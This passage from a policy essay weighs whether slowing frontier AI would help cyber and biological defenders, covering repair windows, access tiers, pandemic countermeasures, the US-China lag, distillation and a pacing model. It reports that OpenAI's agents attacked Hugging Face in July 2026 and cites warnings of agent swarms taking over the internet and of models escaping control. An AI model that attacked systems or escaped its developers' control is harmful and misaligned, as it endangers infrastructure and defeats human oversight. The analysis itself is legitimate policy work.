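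If the slowdown delays open-weight developers by three months too, the next model's window is unchanged, and maintainers have three more months to work through the current backlog before new findings arrive. Some open-weight developers may learn from frontier models' outputs, so slowing the frontier could slow them too.

A slowdown helps more when the attack comes from the frontier model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and no outside attacker had to obtain the model. This kind of danger arrives when the company builds the model, whatever open-weight developers do, so a three-month delay gives everyone else three more months to repair what they can with the models they have. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026) reported Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm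 of agents that could take over the entire internet. If his forecast is right, how well the internet is defended when a frontier company builds such a system matters more than how far open-weight models lag behind.

Slower development would also let defenders finish more rounds of repairs for each doubling in the length of task that models can manage. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months and repairs that take 120 days, defenders complete about 1.2 rounds per doubling. If progress were half as fast, they would complete about 2.4. As in the simple model, protection doubles only if attackers slow down as much as the frontier does.

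### Giving defenders the model first

Restricting access to a model can give defenders a lead without slowing development. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and in October 2026 it merged its two access schemes into one with three tiers. The lowest tier covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. The next adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test, and the highest is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders access with looser safeguards.

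The lead goes only to defenders who qualify. Anthropic expects many companies to get into the lowest tier within days, but individual researchers can't enter the middle one, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in 50 runs of a benchmark of multistage cyber operations. With the lowest tier's safeguards, the model was blocked at some point in 46 runs and succeeded in the other four. With the middle tier's safeguards, it was never blocked and succeeded in 34. The blocks are presumably intentional, because the benchmark consists of attacks. But defenders often test a network by attacking it, and a small team that can't get into the middle tier will have trouble doing that with this model.

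Secrecy can also slow repairs. At first, partners in Project Glasswing had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers and others. Until then, a partner that found a flaw in software that others also used might not have been free to tell everyone who needed to repair it.

Governments have made this kind of mistake before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement between states to coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its 41 members added controls related to "intrusion software", mainly because companies were selling spying tools to repressive governments. The new controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the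 software itself.

Much of the trouble came from the word "technology", which in export law includes technical information. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may have to explain exactly how someone could exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in May 2015 to apply the controls, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw abroad, or even to discuss it with a colleague of another nationality. The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to renegotiate the controls.

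In December 2017, four years after introducing the controls, the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to cyber incidents. That delay was many times longer than any repair window in the table, and the American rules took effect only in 2022. The members had wanted to restrict sellers of spyware, but the controls also covered technology that defenders need, and initially included no exception for reporting and fixing flaws.

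The suspension of Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a faster version of this. The US government recalled the model three days after Anthropic released it to vetted defenders, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The recall delayed defenders' access without delaying open-weight developers, which is the worst combination for the repair window.

The comparison with the Wassenaar controls applies mainly to measures that restrict a capability by what it can be used for. The controls weren't a slowdown of AI, and a limit on training runs wouldn't stop anyone from reporting a flaw. A law that limited models able to write exploits, for example, would need an exemption from the start for people who write exploits to check whether a repair works.

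### More time with today's models, or better models sooner?

Supporters of pacing, such as Leicht, think defenders need time to absorb the models they have. The backlog of unfixed flaws supports this view. Maintainers have known about thousands of open-source flaws for months without fixing them, and a stronger model would find more. Weaker models are useful too. Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software before its release in February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Under a slowdown, defenders would still have these models, along with the security firms and engineers who do the slow part of the work.

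The opposing view is that stronger models could get rid of old flaws for good. A program contains a finite number of vulnerabilities, so if defenders use a strong model to find and fix every flaw it can detect, an attacker who later gets an equally strong model will find little. Anthropic expects models like Mythos eventually to let developers catch flaws before releasing software, so nobody would have to install a fix later. It describes the present period, when people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly, as a risky interim. Anyone who thinks better models would end this period has a reason to want them soon.

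Mozilla's experience with the Firefox browser shows why stronger models matter. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. So a stronger model found many flaws that the weaker one had apparently missed, and because Mozilla controls its own code, it could repair them. Without Mythos, those flaws would have stayed in the browser for some later attacker to find. (Some of the difference may come from better tools or a more thorough search, since the two counts were not a controlled comparison.)

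Many of the entries on Anthropic's public list are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. Newer programming languages prevent most such errors automatically. A stronger model might also be able to reliably rewrite old programs in one of these languages, which could remove thousands of flaws at once, including those nobody has found. Maintainers would still have to trust the rewritten program and users would have to install it, so the gain would come slowly for equipment that people rarely update.

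Amodei wants to slow the frontier, but he writes in his November essay that AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools for defending" against careless or malicious AI. These positions are consistent if today's models can already do most of the defensive work that people have capacity for, but not if the important repairs need a model that doesn't exist yet.

The most useful evidence on this question would be how the number of installed fixes changes when defenders get a better model. If a new model finds ten times as many flaws but people fix only twice as many, most of its immediate benefit is lost, and more time with the old model would be more valuable. If fixes also rise tenfold, as they roughly did at Mozilla, delaying the new model would leave many flaws unfixed for longer. To measure this, open-source maintainers would have to publish more about their queues than they do now,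 and someone would have to track whether fixes are installed as well as released, which Anthropic's dashboard doesn't do.

Searching the same program with each new model would show whether its flaws are running out. If the next two or three models find very little in a version of Firefox that Mythos has already searched, defenders can realistically clear old flaws for good, and the first to do so will be much safer. If each model finds hundreds more, defenders are still far from clearing them all and will need time for repairs after every advance.

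The value of a slowdown also depends on whether it would delay attackers. If they rely on open-weight models that keep advancing regardless, slowing the frontier shortens the repair window, which counts against a slowdown however large the backlog is. If the danger comes from frontier models themselves, or if the followers slow down as well, the backlog makes a strong case for more time, especially for open-source software that volunteers maintain. Companies that run their own code on their own machines have less to gain from waiting and more to lose, because they can use a better model to develop and install fixes within weeks.

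## Which biological defences depend on frontier AI, and which on time?

Protecting people from a new disease takes longer than fixing software, because most of it is physical work in laboratories, hospitals and factories.

Before anyone falls ill, companies that make DNA to order can check each order and refuse the dangerous ones. If a disease spreads anyway, laboratories can find it early by sequencing (reading) the genetic material in samples from patients or sewage. Respirators and cleaner indoor air slow the spread while researchers design a vaccine or drug and test it in trials. Manufacturers then have to produce enough for everyone, unless governments already hold a stockpile. Better AI would speed up some of these steps a great deal and others hardly at all.

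### Esvelt's argument for delay

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that time favours the defence. He was worried mainly about research programmes that look for viruses capable of causing a pandemic and publish what they find. He wrote that nobody yet knew of a credible example, but that once someone identified one and published its genome, thousands of people would be able to make it. He estimated that perhaps 30,000 people had both a doctorate and the necessary skills.

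His plan is to keep the information and materials away from attackers until the world can detect and block any outbreak. He thinks a treaty against the riskiest experiments would delay the spread of dangerous knowledge without slowing useful medicine. Secure screening of all DNA orders could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Meanwhile, governments would build up early detection, protective equipment and air treatment. He believes this technology is within reach and would cost "a tiny fraction of existing defence budgets".

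Delay favours defence in this plan because attackers are waiting for knowledge that doesn't exist yet or that few people can use. Defenders mostly need to buy, test and install things that people already know how to make, so they lose little if science moves more slowly.

The argument also applies to AI if better models would spread dangerous skills faster. Esvelt cites estimates that other laboratories reproduce a typical advance in biotechnology after about one year, undergraduates and others with moderate skills after five, and high-school students after 12 or 13. An AI model that could teach laboratory work well might shorten all of these times.

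Suppose a government needs four years to equip its essential workers with good respirators. If a dangerous method takes five years to reach people with moderate skills, the equipment is ready a year early. If AI cuts the five years to three, the equipment is a year late. A slowdown that restored one of the two lost years would be enough for the equipment to be ready in time.

Esvelt co-founded organisations that work on DNA screening and early warning, so he has a stake in some of these defences. Several of his figures are also rough. The plan depends on someone spending the money, and a year's delay adds nothing if governments order no respirators during it.

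### Screening DNA orders

In 2022 the main weakness in screening was that not everyone did it. Esvelt wrote that members of an industry group checked their customers and orders at considerable expense, but that it was easy to find companies outside the group that presumably did not. A stronger general model might make it cheaper to review suspicious orders, but it would still take a law or pressure from customers to make an unwilling company review them.

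Screening also has to keep up with specialised biological models. Developers train these on biological data, such as protein sequences, to do narrow jobs like designing new proteins. They are separate from general frontier models such as Claude or GPT, and anyone can download many of them. A slowdown of frontier AI might not cover them.

In a computer simulation, Microsoft scientists used freely available protein-design tools to produce thousands of altered versions of a toxin, most of which might have passed the screening software that DNA companies use. Researchers from several organisations did not publicise the gap while they developed a fix, which took ten months according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. They published their findings in *Science* in October 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein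 design tools*, after companies had begun using the updated software.

A pause in general frontier models would have given these researchers no extra time, because the danger came from tools the pause wouldn't have covered. The repair didn't need a better frontier model either. It took about 300 days, compared with Project Zero's 120 days for a software flaw, and improved protein-design tools may require further repairs.

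Slowing the specialised tools as well would give the screeners more time. But researchers use the same kind of tool to design vaccines and drugs, so this would also delay those defences, which a narrower slowdown would not. General models matter here mainly because they can help someone without much training use a specialised tool. A government that slowed only the general models would delay that help while experts kept the tools they already use.

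### Detection, respirators and cleaner air

Most disease tests check for something already known. Esvelt recommends untargeted sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. He says it can reliably detect any biological threat that is spreading exponentially, even one nobody has seen before. The price of sequencing has fallen exponentially. Better AI could help analysts sort unusual results, but it can't find a virus in a city where nobody collects samples. The number of regular sampling sites depends on budgets and staff, and a slowdown would give health authorities more time to add sites.

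Protective equipment depends even less on AI. Esvelt wants the people who provide food, water, power, policing and healthcare to be able to keep working through a severe pandemic without catching the disease. He wrote that even the best-prepared countries did not have enough protective equipment for most of these workers. He recommends comfortable, durable powered respirators, and wants proof that they work reliably before anyone depends on them. Engineers can test them with today's knowledge, but ordering millions of them and making sure they fit is slow.

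He also recommends overhead lamps that kill germs with low-wavelength light, and says they can remove more than 90 percent of germs from the air and surfaces within seconds. He says only that the light appears harmless to people, so regulators may reasonably want longer studies before approving it for every school and office. AI can't shorten a study of how several years of exposure affect people's eyes and skin.

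Respirators and lamps also work against diseases that nobody has identified yet. A government can therefore stockpile respirators and install lamps long before an outbreak, and every extra month before the danger arrives can add protection. The case for a slowdown is as strong here as for any other part of the chain, provided that these defences are funded.

### How much of a vaccine's timetable is design?

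The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Designing the vaccine can take very little of that time. Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine, one of the fastest ever developed, on 13 January 2020, a few days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

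| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the finished design to the first volunteer's injection | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| From the first injection to the start of the large trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| From the start of the large trial to US authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

The 340 days in the table all came after the vaccine was designed. To meet the 100-day target, the company would have had to save another 240 days. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. If better AI had also halved the time needed to make and check the first doses, it would have saved about 32 more. Even if that stage had taken no time, trials and review would still have taken 277 days.

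The large trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch COVID-19 before comparing those who got the vaccine with those who didn't. Better AI can help plan such a trial, recruit volunteers and prepare the paperwork, but it can't make volunteers encounter the virus sooner.

The design was quick partly because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses, including the one that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Planners hope to prepare for other families of viruses in the same way, by developing prototype vaccines and arranging trial sites and factories in advance. AI could help with the prototypes, but arranging the sites and factories takes contracts, staff and practice. A slowdown would leave more time for that work before AI made attacks easier.

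A vaccine in 100 days might still arrive after most of the damage. Esvelt said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. A deliberately released pathogen could spread faster. After a vaccine is authorised, factories still have to make the doses and clinics have to give them to people. In his 2022 paper, Esvelt expected this to take months at the very least, if researchers could develop a vaccine at all. Until then, respirators and clean air would have to protect people from a fast-spreading disease.

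### The case for getting better AI sooner

Better AI could matter most for vaccines and drugs that researchers don't know how to make. Scientists have worked on an HIV vaccine for about four decades without producing one that regulators could approve, so design can be the obstacle. A drug that works against a whole family of viruses would be even more valuable. A government could finish the trials and most of the manufacturing before an outbreak, and keep the drug in a stockpile. If designing such a drug requires a stronger general model, delaying the model would also delay the stockpile.

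Amodei, who now wants to pace frontier AI, argued in 2024 that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He accepted that experiments and trials take time, but thought very effective treatments would get through them faster. That is plausible, since a smaller trial can detect a large benefit. But Moderna's Covid vaccine prevented about 94 percent of illness in its large trial, and the last stage still took 144 days, even in an emergency.

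Even when a drug needs better AI, slowing AI progress can help if the helpful model comes before the dangerous one. Suppose a model that can design the drug arrives in month 12, and a model that lets many more people cause a pandemic arrives in month 36. Trials and manufacture take 48 months, however good the AI is.

| Path | Model that designs the drug | Drug ready | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
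| Full speed | Month 12 | Month 60 | Month 36 |
| Half speed | Month 24 | Month 72 | Month 72 |
| 24-month pause before the drug-designing model | Month 36 | Month 84 | Month 60 |
| 24-month pause just after it | Month 12 | Month 60 | Month 60 |

At full speed, the drug is ready two years after the danger arrives. Half speed delays the drug by one year and the danger by three, so the drug is ready just in time. An early pause doesn't help, because it delays both equally. These results assume that no rival builds the dangerous model on the original schedule and that AI can't shorten the trials. If AI cut the trials from 48 months to 24, the drug would be ready in time, in month 36, without a slowdown.

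Natural pandemics are a stronger objection, because they can happen without a dangerous AI model. If one comes in month 65, people on the half-speed path will face it without a drug that they would have had at full speed. A slowdown might also delay cures for ordinary diseases that better AI could help find. Anyone who thinks natural outbreaks are the greater danger, and that general models are close to producing such treatments, has a good reason to oppose a slowdown. But if specialised models can produce the treatments, this is a reason to exempt those models rather than to hurry the general ones.

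### Do today's models help people without training?

If general models already helped beginners a great deal, slowing the next ones would come too late to prevent that. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help beginners in a laboratory rather than with written questions. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

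Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. They received no instructions beyond the goals and safety training, and they could try as often as they liked. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. The group with AI succeeded more often at growing human cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

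Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

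The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is good evidence that 2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that might matter if many people tried.

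It does weaken one of Esvelt's claims. He wrote that detailed written instructions had broadly succeeded in removing the need for hands-on knowledge. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some skills are easier to learn by watching, and more than nine in ten people failed to complete the central tasks. (Eight weeks is also much less time than a determined person might take. And growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard for exactly this reason, turned out to be much easier than they thought.)

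The models have changed a great deal since the study. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The models often gave them wrong information about one of the central tasks. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems specialised for biology that make far fewer mistakes, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The study also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

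Developers have to judge the danger before such evidence exists. They set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. That July, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm. Both decisions are consistent with the trial, because the companies were guarding against a danger that neither they nor the trial could rule out.

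Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A company that wanted this kind of evidence before each release would have to slow down or run much faster trials, but beginners can't learn laboratory work much faster. With a slowdown, the models tested would still be near the frontier when the results came out.

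Hong and colleagues also cite demonstrations in which AI sped up trained researchers' work. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, whereas a beginner may not notice the error. If this pattern holds, current models help vaccine researchers more than untrained attackers, which is a reason to keep those models in use. It is less clear whether the next model would keep that advantage, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is especially useful to people who can't catch them.

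### What a three-year pause in virus research stopped

Biology has already had a pause meant to give people time to assess a danger. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu virus with a deadly one. That October the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Supporters said that such experiments could help prevent pandemics by showing which natural viruses might become dangerous. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic.

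*Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (NIH, 2014) announced the pause at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The pause did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes or most studies of natural viruses (U.S. Government, 2014). The government stopped work under its contracts and asked researchers with grants to stop voluntarily, but privately funded research could continue.

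The pause still covered some work on countermeasures. Several groups were adapting the MERS virus to make mice ill so they could test vaccines and drugs on them. Mice are mammals, so the rule applied, even though the researchers argued that the changes were unlikely to make the virus worse for people. KBIA (2014) quoted one of them, Matthew Frieman, saying this was "potentially the worst time" for a pause because people were still catching MERS. Flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry said her order to stop also covered monitoring of circulating flu viruses, which the government said it hadn't intended to affect.

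Agency heads could exempt research from the pause if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the word "urgently" mattered, because necessary research that could wait would not qualify. But by 18 December, only two months after the pause began, NIH had exempted all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). Even Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the riskier flu experiments, thought it reasonable to let the coronavirus work resume. By contrast, the makers of the Wassenaar controls took four years to agree a comparable exemption for security researchers.

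NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Its director, Francis Collins, later gave the total as 21 and said that 10 of them had eventually received funding through exemptions, as Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported. Five of the exempted projects were on flu and five on MERS, according to the New York Times report *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* divides the remaining 11 into eight on flu and three on MERS. It also reports that the halted work included attempts to develop better seasonal flu vaccines, but doesn't name the projects.

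People disagree about what the 11 projects would have contributed. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the bird flu studies that started the controversy, said his group would now propose experiments it had been unable to do. Discover reported that some of the paused projects were out of date by the time the pause ended. But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said that such experiments had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness". If he was right, the pause delayed vaccine research by about two months on a handful of projects. Nobody knows how many accidents it prevented, if any.

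The pause also lasted far longer than planned. The government had expected its review to take 12 months, but NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) came out on 19 December 2017, 38 months after the pause began. A contractor delivered the main analysis of risks and benefits after about 18 months, and officials took another 20 to settle the new policy. An earlier voluntary pause by flu researchers, which began in January 2012, was planned to last 60 days but lasted a year.

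A slowdown of frontier AI that ends only when governments agree on new rules could overrun in the same way. Programmes to deploy respirators, lamps and sequencing would benefit from the extra years if they had the money. A treatment that needed the next general model would be delayed until governments agreed.

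## Do rivals and open models keep advancing while the frontier slows?

A slowdown holds back only the developers who agree to it or whose government imposes it. If an equally advanced competitor carries on, the dangerous model arrives as soon as it would have without the slowdown and, as with the water utilities, there may be less protection when it does.

If a competitor is some months behind, a slowdown shrinks the leader's advantage. Amodei accepts that this limits how much American companies can slow. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that if they slow by more than their lead over China, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, puts that lead at six to nine months in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* and says that "every month counts".

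Supporters of pacing reply that Chinese companies learn so much from American ones that they would slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse methods to steal. How much this helps depends on how far behind Chinese companies are now and how far behind they would be if they couldn't learn from American ones.

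### How far behind the followers are

Many estimates start from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces the index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on it by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of between four and 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026.

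The difference between four months and seven is partly a matter of definition. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent frontier model that it had plausibly matched. Because the scores are uncertain, a plausible match only means that the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled results. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so it is debatable whether Kimi had caught up.

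The true gaps are probably larger. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The gap may also be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

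### What they take from the leaders

ChinaTalk says the Chinese companies are "drafting", like a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and similar methods, and a follower can skip some of that work by imitating the result.

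Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model improved its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Matching a frontier model takes far more data, but Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected over 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Followers also save money by waiting. Leading companies pay high prices for new datasets and training tasks, which suppliers often sell more cheaply some months later. Researchers at other companies can read about a promising technique, hear about it from friends, or try harder once they know it works. Spies can also steal methods or a whole model.

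Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assesses which of these matter most. It argues that copying methods probably doesn't close much of the gap, because ideas travel in both directions and a follower still has to do its own training run, which might take three months. It gives more weight to distillation. The evidence is patchy, but distillation may let a company reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The benefit also varies greatly between skills, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out.

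ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. Most of this estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

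Saif Khan, quoted in Hindustan Times, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But he has written about pacing for IFP, so his estimate may not be independent.

The estimated lead depends heavily on which compute ratio one uses. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each adds about 3.25 months to the lead. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China, and that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. By the same arithmetic, those ratios would give leads of about ten months and six months respectively.

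If the company figure is right, compute alone explains nearly all of the gap Epoch observes, and Chinese companies gain very little from following. This can't be ruled out, because a single company trains each model. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years, which would leave more of the gap to be explained by following. The ratio also varies widely between companies. According to Epoch's essay, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

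### What a slowdown does to a follower

Suppose that an American company working at full speed would build and release a dangerous model in month 6, and that a Chinese company would match it in month 13. If the Chinese company depends on following the American one, it will match the model seven months after the American release or in month 19 by its own efforts, whichever comes first. If its progress is independent, it will get there in month 13 whatever the American company does.

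| American policy | American model | Chinese model, if it depends on following | Chinese model, if its progress is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Month 6 | Month 13 | Month 13 |
| Slow down by 6 months | Month 12 | Month 19 | Month 13 |
| Slow down by 12 months | Month 18 | Month 19 | Month 13 |
| Stop for good | Never | Month 19 | Month 13 |

If the Chinese company depends on following the American leader, a slowdown delays both equally for the first six months, so the American lead stays at seven months. Each month of slowdown after that shortens the lead by a month. If the Chinese company is independent, the lead starts shrinking at once, and a slowdown of more than seven months puts China ahead.

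The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped, which is closer to the first case. A year is longer than the present gap, which makes sense if a follower slows down when it has less to copy.

A slowdown's effect on defenders depends on whether they need the new American model. If the slowdown lasts six months and the Chinese rival advances independently, a government stockpiling respirators still has 13 months before the Chinese model arrives, the same as without the slowdown. A security team that needs the American model to find software flaws has only one month to use it before the Chinese model arrives, instead of seven.

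American companies have tried to stop distillation, and success would also change these dates. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers trying to extract it. Anthropic says this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent so far, though it expects them to find ways round the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a large grey market in China that resells access to Claude, and notes that hiding a model's reasoning does little to hide the code it writes or the steps it takes. Chinese companies seem to have copied most in coding, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research and for hacking.

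If the companies did end distillation and other kinds of following, the Chinese model in the example would arrive in month 19 even without a slowdown. That would help defenders, who would have the American model for 13 months before the Chinese one arrived. But a slowdown would shrink that lead from its first month. With or without following, the longest slowdown that keeps the Americans ahead is about 13 months, because it depends on what the Chinese company can do alone.

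Chip controls are different, because they reduce what China can do alone. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small amount of compute to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's total, and about a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models. It is uncertain whether the government will enforce the rule. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the president of Tencent expects the company to train its models more slowly, but also that the largest Chinese companies have probably stockpiled many advanced chips.

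The gap between Chinese and American models over the next year should show whether Chinese companies progress more slowly when they have less to copy. But any slowdown will be hard to attribute to that alone, because they are losing access to chips and to American models' outputs at about the same time.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

A limit on compute, or on the use of AI to automate research, delays the American model itself. ChinaTalk expects this to shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one did, so a company that gives up half its research compute falls back by much less than half. At 3.25 months per doubling, halving compute shortens the lead by about three months. Gan gets a similar figure from a different scenario, in which cutting capability research from 50 to 25 percent of compute lengthens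 an 18-month development period by about four months.

If frontier companies build models on schedule but release them later, their real lead over Chinese companies stays the same or grows, because Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't use. If distillation speeds those companies up by six months, a six-month release delay deprives them of about six months of new model outputs to train on.

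A later release wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI would still have had the model on the original date. Delaying a release slows copying with little sacrifice, but only a limit on development slows the arrival of a model that might escape control.

Theft could undo either measure. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could close most of it overnight by stealing models or methods. Frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state, and he thinks pacing would give them time to improve their security. A release delay makes better security more urgent, because a thief could get a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

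The copies are also likely to be less safe than the originals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that a developer can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. If the developer then publishes the copy as an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it. A slowdown can delay new copies but cannot affect those already downloaded.

### When would competing companies slow down by choice?

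American companies also watch one another, and the gaps between them are much smaller than the gap between the two countries. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government making them.

At every moment, each company chooses a speed of development from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (the maximum). The more capable company sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

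A company's profit grows at rate α for each unit of capability it gains, and shrinks at rate β, which is smaller than α, for each unit its rival gains. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which the companies move forward together at the speed of safety. A company that paces gives up 1 − g units of capability in each unit of time. The profit growth it loses depends on its rival:

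if both companies pace: (1 − g) × (α − β)

if only one paces: (1 − g) × α

The second loss is larger because the rival does not also slow down. Fudenberg and Koh compare both amounts with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which endless racing would be worth as much to the companies as it is under the real hazard, which may rise. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither company can do better by changing only its own plan.

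If the effective hazard is below the first amount, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is above the second, a company gains by holding back for a while even when its rival races, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

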